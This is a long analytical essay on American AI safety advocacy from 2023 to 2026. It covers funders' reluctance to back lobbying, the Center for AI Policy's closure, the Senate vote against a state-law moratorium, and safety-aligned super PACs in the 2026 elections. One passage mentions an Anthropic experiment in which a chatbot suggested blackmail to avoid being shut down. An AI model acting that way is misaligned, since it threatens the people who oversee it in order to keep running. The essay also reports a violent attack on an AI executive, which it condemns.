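Green-Lowe, the Center's director, counted people instead of money. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He sorted people mostly by job title and left out government staff and his own ten employees, whom he expected to lose their jobs. If all ten had counted as advocates, the ratio would have been about 3.1. The former researcher thought five to one was more realistic but didn't publish a count.

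In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025, Green-Lowe argued that this ratio was backwards. He described the value of policy work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the people promoting them, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if P is close to zero. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, who are very useful when there are a thousand carpenters but not when there is only one.

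The formula supports hiring more advocates, but not necessarily more advocates than researchers. If Q and P each rise in proportion to the number of staff, an even split is best. Moving from 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates to about 129 of each would increase Q × P by almost half. Green-Lowe wanted advocates to outnumber researchers because he thought the field already had plenty of good ideas that nobody was promoting, and he listed eleven of them.

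Donors' preferences also affected careers. According to the former researcher, more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them to go directly into advocacy. A donor who later wanted to fund a campaign would have had trouble finding experienced people to run it.

### What the funders said

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder. In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that the organisation was very unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. He said it had therefore mostly funded training and basic research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He added that many of its grantees did propose rules that nearly all the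 leading AI companies opposed, and that most of the guesses he had seen about why it rejected particular groups were wrong.

In another post in *lukeprog's quick takes*, speaking for himself, Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He thought people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips, AI companies' scaling policies and the international network of AI safety institutes. None of these achievements is an American law requiring companies to make their models safe, which would probably need the political will he said was missing.

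In December 2023, Trevor Levin, who had recently joined Open Philanthropy, replied to a critic who thought the organisation was too wary of campaigns and lobbying. Levin wrote that its strategy was "pretty bullish" on advocacy, but that it had taken a while to hire staff who could judge the opportunities (tlevin, 2023, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*). He named the think tank Institute for Progress and the policy writer Sam Hammond as advocacy grantees.

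Levin then said that he was personally "very, very nervous" about advocates winning quick victories with bad arguments, and that he wanted the issue to keep support in both parties. He thought it was good to make people aware that AI could be catastrophic, but was unsure about demanding a pause. Polls suggested that the public would accept one, but the demand might put off the experts whom policymakers were likely to consult.

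Open Philanthropy had trouble balancing its grants politically. Muehlhauser said most people in AI policy were left of centre, so he considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected. But Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, but he had found few projects good enough to recommend. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had kept it from meeting the people who could run such projects.

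The former researcher looked up which funders had supported 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby without limit. Green-Lowe published or described the replies the Center received. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* adds that Open Philanthropy's large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation covered both its charitable work and its lobbying.

| Funder | Record on advocacy groups by 2025 | Response to the Center for AI Policy |
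|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Backed Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Progress and Sam Hammond | Refused, citing doubts about its political skill |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Backed several groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice | Funded it, though some of the fund's advisers preferred other groups |
| Future of Life Institute | Had its own lobbying arm; gave to Encode Justice but rarely to other lobbying groups | Had not announced a decision by May 2025 |
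| Longview Philanthropy | No published grants to 501(c)(4) groups, but it published few grants of any kind | Refused, while calling its work good |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No known grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Refused in March 2024 with a standard letter |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Not reported | Refused without giving a reason |
| Founders Pledge | Did not fund 501(c)(4) groups | No application reported |

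Some of these funders faced practical obstacles. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to 501(c)(4) groups, and the former researcher estimated that this cut such groups off from about 38 percent of American giving. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several of them, so it was possible for a funder to pay for lobbying.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' staff. He looked up the careers of grantmakers at five funders, counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political advocates, and concluded that the grantmakers funded research because they understood it best. His count can't prove this, since a funder that preferred research for good reasons would also hire researchers. But Levin's remark about staff capacity suggests that Open Philanthropy had found advocacy hard to evaluate.

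Open Philanthropy hired a politics specialist in April 2025. It also advertised for one or two people for its "AI policy engagement and advocacy work" in an undated job notice, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*. Some of those hired might direct $10 million to $30 million in grants.

### What the Center for AI Policy did

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. In April 2024 it published a model law, the Responsible AI Act, which would have required a licence for the most advanced AI systems. Independent auditors would test a system before release, and a small new government office could block the release if it found the audit inadequate.

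The draft would also let people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster sue as a group. Large data centres would have to check who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government would get limited emergency powers to act against an AI system that was escaping human control. The Center estimated that the rules would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. In April 2025 it revised the draft to appeal more to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on a new bureaucracy.

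The Center didn't ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that when its staff raised a pause or a ban with congressional staffers, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but when they talked about audits, staffers invited them back. This is some of the best evidence for the cautious groups' view that groups lose access when they make extreme demands, though it comes from one organisation's recollection of its own meetings.

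Besides holding 406 meetings with congressional staffers, the Center reached more than 150 staffers through eight briefings in two years, on subjects such as education and cybersecurity. According to Green-Lowe, the edits that three offices accepted to their bills gave a safety office more power, protected safety officials' financial independence, or assigned new powers to an agency able to use them. He wouldn't name the offices, so the claim is hard to check.

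The Center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, including the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A terrorist might use AI to design a dangerous sequence and order it by post. The Center was the only organisation listed as supporting the bill. Green-Lowe thought this signalled to Congress that experts didn't consider the danger important. The case supports his complaint about the shortage of advocates, since the bill was cheap and fairly uncontroversial, and other groups worried about the same danger.

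When asked whether all this had reduced the risk from AI, the former researcher said "we don't really know". The Center had mostly been preparing for a future crisis, when Congress might want a bill quickly and would turn to people it already knew. Ezra Klein had recommended a similar strategy in 2023. With this strategy, donors had little to judge the Center by until the crisis came.

### Why the money ran out

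In 2024 the Center raised money easily. Several donors promised six-figure sums after half an hour on Zoom, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours and raising a year's pay for them took one hour. By January 2025 he had a team of ten and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Then the Center's funding fell by more than half. In May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one more month, and by June it had stopped operating.

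The clearest explanation is in Open Philanthropy's final email, which Green-Lowe published. Open Philanthropy praised the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It considered the Center's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but not strong enough. It also mentioned an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because of their tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities". It said that several organisations were now doing good advocacy and that there weren't enough donors for them all.

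People who knew the funders told the former researcher that the Center's own mistakes were the main cause. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. It then had to reorganise, which only partly helped. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The researcher had first blamed the funders' attitude to advocacy, but gave these mistakes more weight after the conversations.

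The email supports both explanations. Open Philanthropy had specific doubts about the Center, and it had already funded another lobbying group, so it can't have opposed all lobbying. It also said that lobbying groups had to meet a higher standard than other applicants. The Center might have survived if funders had judged it by the standard they used for research institutes.

Other funders gave reasons that are harder to reconcile. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that the Center would give up its clear message about extinction to gain political influence, whereas the usual fear was that such a message would reduce its influence. Another manager, who had worked at the Center, found political advocacy unpromising in general. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." MIRI also turned down the Center's request for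 money, though it had no objection to sounding extreme.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring rules so that applicants would know what to aim for. One grantmaker replied that groups would then try to raise their scores in unhelpful ways, such as booking hundreds of meetings with unimportant staffers. This is a fair objection to judging the Center by its 406 meetings, but funders could have scored the staffers' seniority too. Written reasons for funders' decisions would also have helped other advocates learn from the Center's failure.

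Some readers suspected that funders were reluctant to pay for advocacy because of their ties to AI companies, such as those Politico had found at Open Philanthropy. The former researcher doubted that profit played a part, and thought some funders just trusted the companies more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a good counterexample to the suspicion, because its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic and still funded groups that wanted to slow AI development, including the Center.

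Bad publicity may have been more important. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for well-known donors to support federal policy work, but didn't know whether this had affected the Center. Open Philanthropy's mention of "heightened sensitivities" is consistent with publicity being a concern.

When the Center closed, it was about to try something closer to a public campaign. It had expanded its student network to 25 colleges and was recruiting teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters through their national associations. It planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in autumn 2025. A senior director at Brookings with over 15 years of experience in public advocacy was also refused funding when he asked Open Philanthropy to support a communications project on AI safety. He told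 Green-Lowe that he didn't know why.

### Could a weak advocate do lasting harm?

The former researcher thought funders set a high bar partly because they feared a clumsy advocate would leave AI safety worse off than if nobody had tried. A bad research paper gets few readers and loses the donor some money, but an advocate might turn a party against safety rules or persuade Congress to pass a bad law. That law could last for decades because Congress rarely repeals a law completely.

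This fear can justify refusing a group that would probably do good. Suppose a donor believes that a bad advocate does five times as much harm as a good one does good. The donor should refuse any group with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. If the harm is as large as the good, the donor should accept any group more likely to be good than bad. The funders didn't publish any such estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether they were too cautious.

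Green-Lowe thought the danger was small and easy to manage. In his view, an advocate who stays calm, listens and is reasonably polite will seldom do more harm than good. The former researcher suggested writing an expiry date into a law to limit the damage if it turned out badly. Like Elmore, they expected politicians to argue about AI anyway, so donors couldn't keep the subject out of politics by refusing to fund careful advocates.

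Nobody the former researcher consulted said the Center had done net harm. This is mildly reassuring, but most of them worked in the same field, and a staffer who had lost patience with the Center would have had little reason to tell them. Levin had described the Center's work as good in 2023, and Longview also called it good when refusing to fund the Center, so the funders don't seem to have thought the work was dangerous. In the Center's case at least, they seem to have objected because they thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

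### Do advocates use up officials' time?

The other worry was that officials have little time for AI, so each meeting with a weak group leaves less time for a strong one. The former researcher, citing Green-Lowe, wrote that the average staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

If one staffer in each of the 535 congressional offices had 25 minutes a year for AI, the total would be about 223 hours. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings in two years, or 203 a year. If each lasted half an hour and involved one of these staffers, the meetings took 101.5 hours a year, about 46 percent of the total. Two groups of the Center's size would have left almost no time for lobbyists from Meta, OpenAI and hundreds of other organisations. Those lobbyists clearly did get meetings, so either the estimate is too low or meetings make staffers spend more time on AI.

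The estimate is certainly too low, because it misreports Green-Lowe's figure for a single AI proposal as a figure for AI as a whole. He imagined a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas with 20 topics each, which leaves 25 hours a year for AI. He divided those hours among 25 competing proposals, then reduced the resulting hour per proposal to 20 or 30 minutes to allow for interruptions. At 25 hours per office, Congress would have 13,375 hours a year for AI, and the Center's meetings would have taken less than 1 percent of them. These numbers are also guesses, but they fit the amount of lobbying that took place better.

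Meetings probably also increase the attention that Congress gives to AI safety. The quarterly half-hour meetings that Green-Lowe described add up to two hours a year for each staffer. Staffers probably would not have agreed to this if they had only 25 minutes for the subject. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, came to the Center's demonstration of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events. The former researcher thought Foster left the demonstration slightly more interested than when he arrived. If meetings do increase attention, advocates for AI safety compete for time mainly with other causes and with the industry, not with each other.

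But the worry is more reasonable for the few offices that matter most. At one meeting a quarter, 203 meetings a year would cover only about 51 people, far fewer than the number of offices in Congress. If seven safety groups each wanted quarterly meetings with the same person, they would need 14 hours a year, over half of the 25 hours in Green-Lowe's model. An influential staffer might well refuse some of the groups, and might judge the rest by the first one they met.

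Refusing to fund a weak group helps only if a stronger one is ready to take its place in meetings with politicians. The Center had two lobbyists for all of Congress. Green-Lowe, who was asking for money at the time, said every advocacy group he knew was missing meetings with important politicians because it had too few staff. If he was right, the groups had too few lobbyists to use all the time Congress would have given them.

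## From quiet work to public campaigns, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models to the government. Three days later Trump told federal agencies to review everything else they had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy. Transformer counts the order among the main results of insider work, along with Britain's AI Safety Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act, and calls these successes fragile.

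Some of the work survived. The Commerce Department had founded an AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but didn't close it. Leicht still called it "embattled" in the 2026 essay *The Flood*. The companies' scaling policies had never depended on the order.

Organised supporters probably couldn't have saved the order. A president can revoke one with a signature, so no legislator had to cast an unpopular vote, and Trump's party had promised the repeal before the election. To stop him, the supporters would have had to be people whose anger he feared. They could have been more useful earlier, by getting Congress to put the reporting rule into a law, which a president can't repeal alone. Within six months of the repeal, Republicans tried to block another set of AI rules and found that many of their own supporters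 wanted to keep them.

### The Senate votes on state AI laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016. In California alone, the moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, led the rewrite of the measure to fit Senate rules. According to Issue One, a political reform group, states that refused to comply risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars in federal funding.

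The bill needed only a simple majority, so the usual 60-vote requirement didn't protect the state laws. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united against the moratorium, so an amendment to remove it needed four Republican votes. With only three, it would fail on a tie. At least three Republicans (Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson) had already rebelled, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. This gave a lot of influence to Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had written bills to protect children online and to stop people from copying artists' voices with AI.

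Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the last few days of the fight. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt rules on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act in return. That night LawAI, a legal research group with roots in effective altruism, wrote an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not do what she wanted. Advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday. At about the same time, the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal.

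The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of voting on amendments, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Thom Tillis, who was opposing every amendment on principle, cast the only vote against removal, according to the blog post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. The tally exaggerates the opposition, because senators had nothing to gain by defending the moratorium once it was certain to lose. Cruz was still hoping to save it the night before, but he voted with the majority.

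### Who stopped the moratorium

Conservatives did the most to change Republican votes. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes a "relentless campaign" by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and social groups. Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". Cheddar's longer version of the story, *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban*, adds that Davis told AP he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Trump's AI adviser and commerce secretary were pressing for the moratorium.

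In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn cited 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had spoken out against the measure. Public Citizen counted 40 attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups as opponents. Issue One said it had mobilised over 60,000 people. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but didn't mention the Republican officials.

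Most of these people wanted to protect children, artists or states' right to make their own laws. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, by a writer who worries about AI catastrophe, concluded that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thought its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

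LawAI's analysis is the best evidence that people close to the safety groups affected the result. It gave Blackburn a legal reason to doubt the compromise on the same day that Bannon and Davis gave her a political one, so nobody can say which persuaded her. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, free legal research would have been useful to her because she already cared about the subject. But the safety groups' expertise worked in this case because other people had supplied a constituency. Without the governors and Bannon's listeners, Blackburn could have kept the deal with little political damage.

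### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that senators had voted against the moratorium because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. He concluded that safety groups already had valuable public support and could ruin it by trying to organise it. Campaigners could instead take the vote as proof that public opposition can beat the AI industry.

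Leicht thought AI policy changed too quickly for a movement to keep up. If organisers had recruited people to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or a limit of 10^25 computing operations on training, neither demand would have been workable by 2025. A few experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but the members of a movement may see dropping it as a betrayal. His example was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with different grievances behind a single demand. After the campaign won, its leaders couldn't redirect those people to another cause.

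A movement for AI safety would also have no good way to tell whether it was winning, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can use figures on deaths to justify moving from seatbelts to speed limits. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

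This is a good objection to organising people around technical thresholds, but it applies to insider work too. Experts helped to write SB 1047, which had fixed thresholds for computing and cost, and Congress doesn't revise laws much faster than a movement revises its demands. Elmore had chosen to call for a pause partly because she thought it would remain safe even if politicians misunderstood the details.

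Leicht also expected other causes to capture the movement. Few people would join because of an argument about losing control of AI, so organisers would recruit those worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, which are easier issues to campaign on. A politician could satisfy these recruits with a law that did nothing about catastrophic risk, and still claim to have regulated AI.

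By November 2026 the movement had gained such allies. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), an adviser to the political group Guardrails Alliance, described the fight for AI regulation as "fundamentally the same type of fight against corporate power" that labour and the populist left had always fought. The adviser wanted laws on chatbots in schools and on workers who lose their jobs to AI, but also discussed a pause and a ban on superintelligence as ways to reduce existential risk, so the original cause had not disappeared.

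Leicht feared that officials would suspect the groups of astroturfing, or presenting a campaign organised by funders as if ordinary citizens had started it. A politician who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI treats them mainly as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If she finds out that a foundation recruited them, she learns much less about other voters, and she may also begin to doubt callers with no link to the foundation. Leicht wrote that senior Trump officials were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the major funders.

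The risk is real, but voters can frighten a politician no matter who organised them. Wealthy conservatives helped fund the Tea Party, and Republicans still feared it because its supporters voted in primaries. Leicht's argument is stronger for a small movement, which can't threaten anyone's seat and has to persuade officials that it speaks for others.

He recommended separate organisations for groups with a specific interest in AI, such as workers or artists, instead of one broad movement. He praised Encode, the youth group formerly called Encode Justice, for combining its work for young people with legislation against child sexual abuse material. An organisation like this can provide political support in one fight after another, and its mistakes don't discredit the whole field.

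Other advocates wanted to go further than Leicht would allow. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the Overton window would be wide enough only when a pause was politically plausible, even if governments eventually chose something else. It added that because ChatGPT was less than four years old, the lack of a mass movement was weak evidence about whether one was possible. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made the more practical objection that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organised would decide what the law contained.

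### How radicals affect moderates

Leicht also worried about guilt by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so he expected a disruptive protest to shape their opinion of the whole field, including researchers who had nothing to do with it. The field had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud. If the same foundations paid for both protesters and think tanks, opponents could easily connect them.

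Researchers on social movements call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers, a consultant who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, told Transformer that a radical flank can help or harm a movement's moderates. She said it helps when it makes an issue more prominent and "all boats rise", and is most likely to do harm when people turn violent and "the whole movement feels tarnished". She cited Insulate Britain's road blockades as a case where it helped, although the group said the blockades had not achieved its goals.

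The example doesn't prove that the blockades caused the policy changes that moderate groups later won, since those groups were also working on insulation. Leicht accepted that radicals can help, but said the research shows this when the public clearly distinguishes moderates from them. The public would have trouble telling moderate and radical AI safety groups apart if they shared funders, events and arguments.

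In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack.

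Industry figures, including OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that many people with no connection to AI safety cheered the attacker on social media. It argued that a broad, organised movement would give angry people something better to do. The climate movement had warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking many attacks on oil executives.

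The Center for AI Safety had already acted as Leicht advised by distancing itself from John Sherman, a former television producer. It hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

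None of this seems to have turned voters against AI regulation, since candidates were advertising their support for it six months after the attack on Altman's home. The effect on officials is harder to judge. Trump administration officials who already distrusted safety groups would have found the attack useful and had no reason to announce a change of mind.

### A book, hunger strikes and paid videos

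MIRI decided in 2024 to address the public but leave protests to others. Its short book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, and Soares toured to promote it. In February 2026 the two men met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. The next month Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race.

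A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India also went on hunger strike in 2025. They addressed the AI companies instead of asking governments to act. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had been frustrated by a brief PauseAI protest. He told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Its main demand was that each company's chief executive promise to pause if all the others did.

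The crowd was tiny for a city with a long history of protest. *The AI safety movement needs normies* blamed this on the movement's insularity and its cautious, complicated demands. Most of the marchers were white men, and some of their signs had slogans outsiders would not have understood. McCoy thought jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw much bigger crowds than extinction.

The videos ControlAI paid for drew far more views than its own YouTube channel. The channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required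 its fellows to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

View counts show what attracts an audience, but not whether viewers changed their minds or called a legislator. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the paper. It then reached 10 million views. Advisers who worried about credibility in 2024 would probably have objected to the new title.

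Paying creators also gave opponents evidence to accuse the campaigns of astroturfing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's examples include openly sponsored videos, and the creators didn't simply repeat their sponsors' views. SciShow's Hank Green said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly".

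### Political funds and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network started with more than $100 million, which it planned to use against candidates who wanted to regulate AI, as campaigners had warned.

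The safety side answered with Public First, a network whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish politicians close to the AI industry. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the related group Guardrails Action warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations. The safety groups of 2024 had not been able to threaten candidates in this way.

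In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by super PACs that wanted more regulation and $27.9 million by those allied with the industry. The table gives her results for the general election in November 2026.

| Network | Main donors | Approach | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Backed candidates in both parties | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
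| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Backed candidates in both parties | Its Democrats won; four of its Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Opposed politicians close to the industry | All their targets lost |

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was one of the winning candidates Public First backed. He won the San Francisco seat in Congress long held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his bill.

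These results don't show that the spending worked. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that day. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and their results mostly followed party lines, which suggests that the national mood mattered far more than its advertisements. Gage describes the campaigns against the industry's allies as "11 for 11", but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat who lost in an excellent year for his party. His defeat is better evidence of the groups' influence, but it is only one race.

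Public First and Leading the Future had spent heavily on opposite sides of an earlier Democratic primary in New York involving Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht wrote that even $19 million for a charismatic candidate hadn't been enough. He also reported that party leaders in Congress were telling members to avoid taking a position on AI, because any race that attracted AI money turned into a fight about AI.

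By October many candidates had stopped avoiding the subject. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose silence Leahy and Gabe had called the "loudest", warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns generally advertise what they think will win votes, so whoever ran the advertisement evidently did not expect voters to find the warning ridiculous.

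Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and said it was preparing for 2028, so it may recover from its defeats.

### New allies and old quarrels

Safety groups also began to sign joint demands with organisations that had other reasons to distrust AI companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said AI was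 the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

The list is evidence against some of the fears of 2024. Public campaigning had not driven either party's sympathisers out of the coalition. In November, garrison (2026) argued in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that support from partisan figures doesn't hurt an issue that is already popular. But phrases such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" are broad enough for people who disagree about almost everything else, so the declaration doesn't show that its signatories would accept the same bill.

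The allies also disagreed about how much safety advocates should give up. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser 2026), a progressive critique, argued that people who really believed in catastrophic risk would sacrifice some of their preferred policies to prevent it. On this view, Leicht's fear of capture looks different, because advocates who think everyone may die should be willing to back a labour law they dislike if the unions will help them reduce that danger in return.

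Safety advocates disagreed about the AI companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described two strategies: persuading developers to stop advancing AI, or keeping the developers considered most responsible in the lead. Public First depended on Anthropic's money, but the adviser to Guardrails Alliance thought no leading AI company would be an ally once a law threatened its profits, and said Anthropic's reputation for safety might be a "branding exercise".

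On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned against. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. In 2023 it had listed AI company leaders, including Anthropic's, at the top of its warning about extinction. With the new statement, it asked the public to judge Anthropic, which had paid for much of the safety side's election campaign.

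Much of the new money did not reach local organisers. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on 25 November, Vael Gates wrote that grassroots groups, whether charities or lobbying groups, had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates thought a constant shortage of money made groups too timid to attempt ambitious projects, and that they needed help within weeks. Gates had founded a grassroots group, and most of the organisations had written their own descriptions for the post, so the post is partly an appeal for funds. But its account fits what happened to the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money just as it was recruiting volunteers.

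A super PAC's television advertisements can make a politician worry about the next election, but they don't recruit grassroots members who will call her office when she is negotiating a bill a year later. Some advocates were only starting to recruit such members. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it, sometimes by ringing bells. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, wrote that most people already wanted AI companies to be more careful, but that the issue wasn't yet very important to them.

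### Trading state laws for federal rules

In mid-2026 a proposal in Congress forced safety groups to decide what they would give up for a federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had turned against licensing in 2024, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to *The Flood*, it would have copied the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money and power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, federal law would have overridden many state laws on AI development, which is known as pre-emption and which the industry had wanted for years.

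A group concerned only with catastrophic risk might have found this a hard choice. Federal rules would apply everywhere, and the federal government has more technical staff and better intelligence than any state. But states had been passing stronger laws each year, and Congress might take a decade to update federal ones. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could no longer pass stronger ones.

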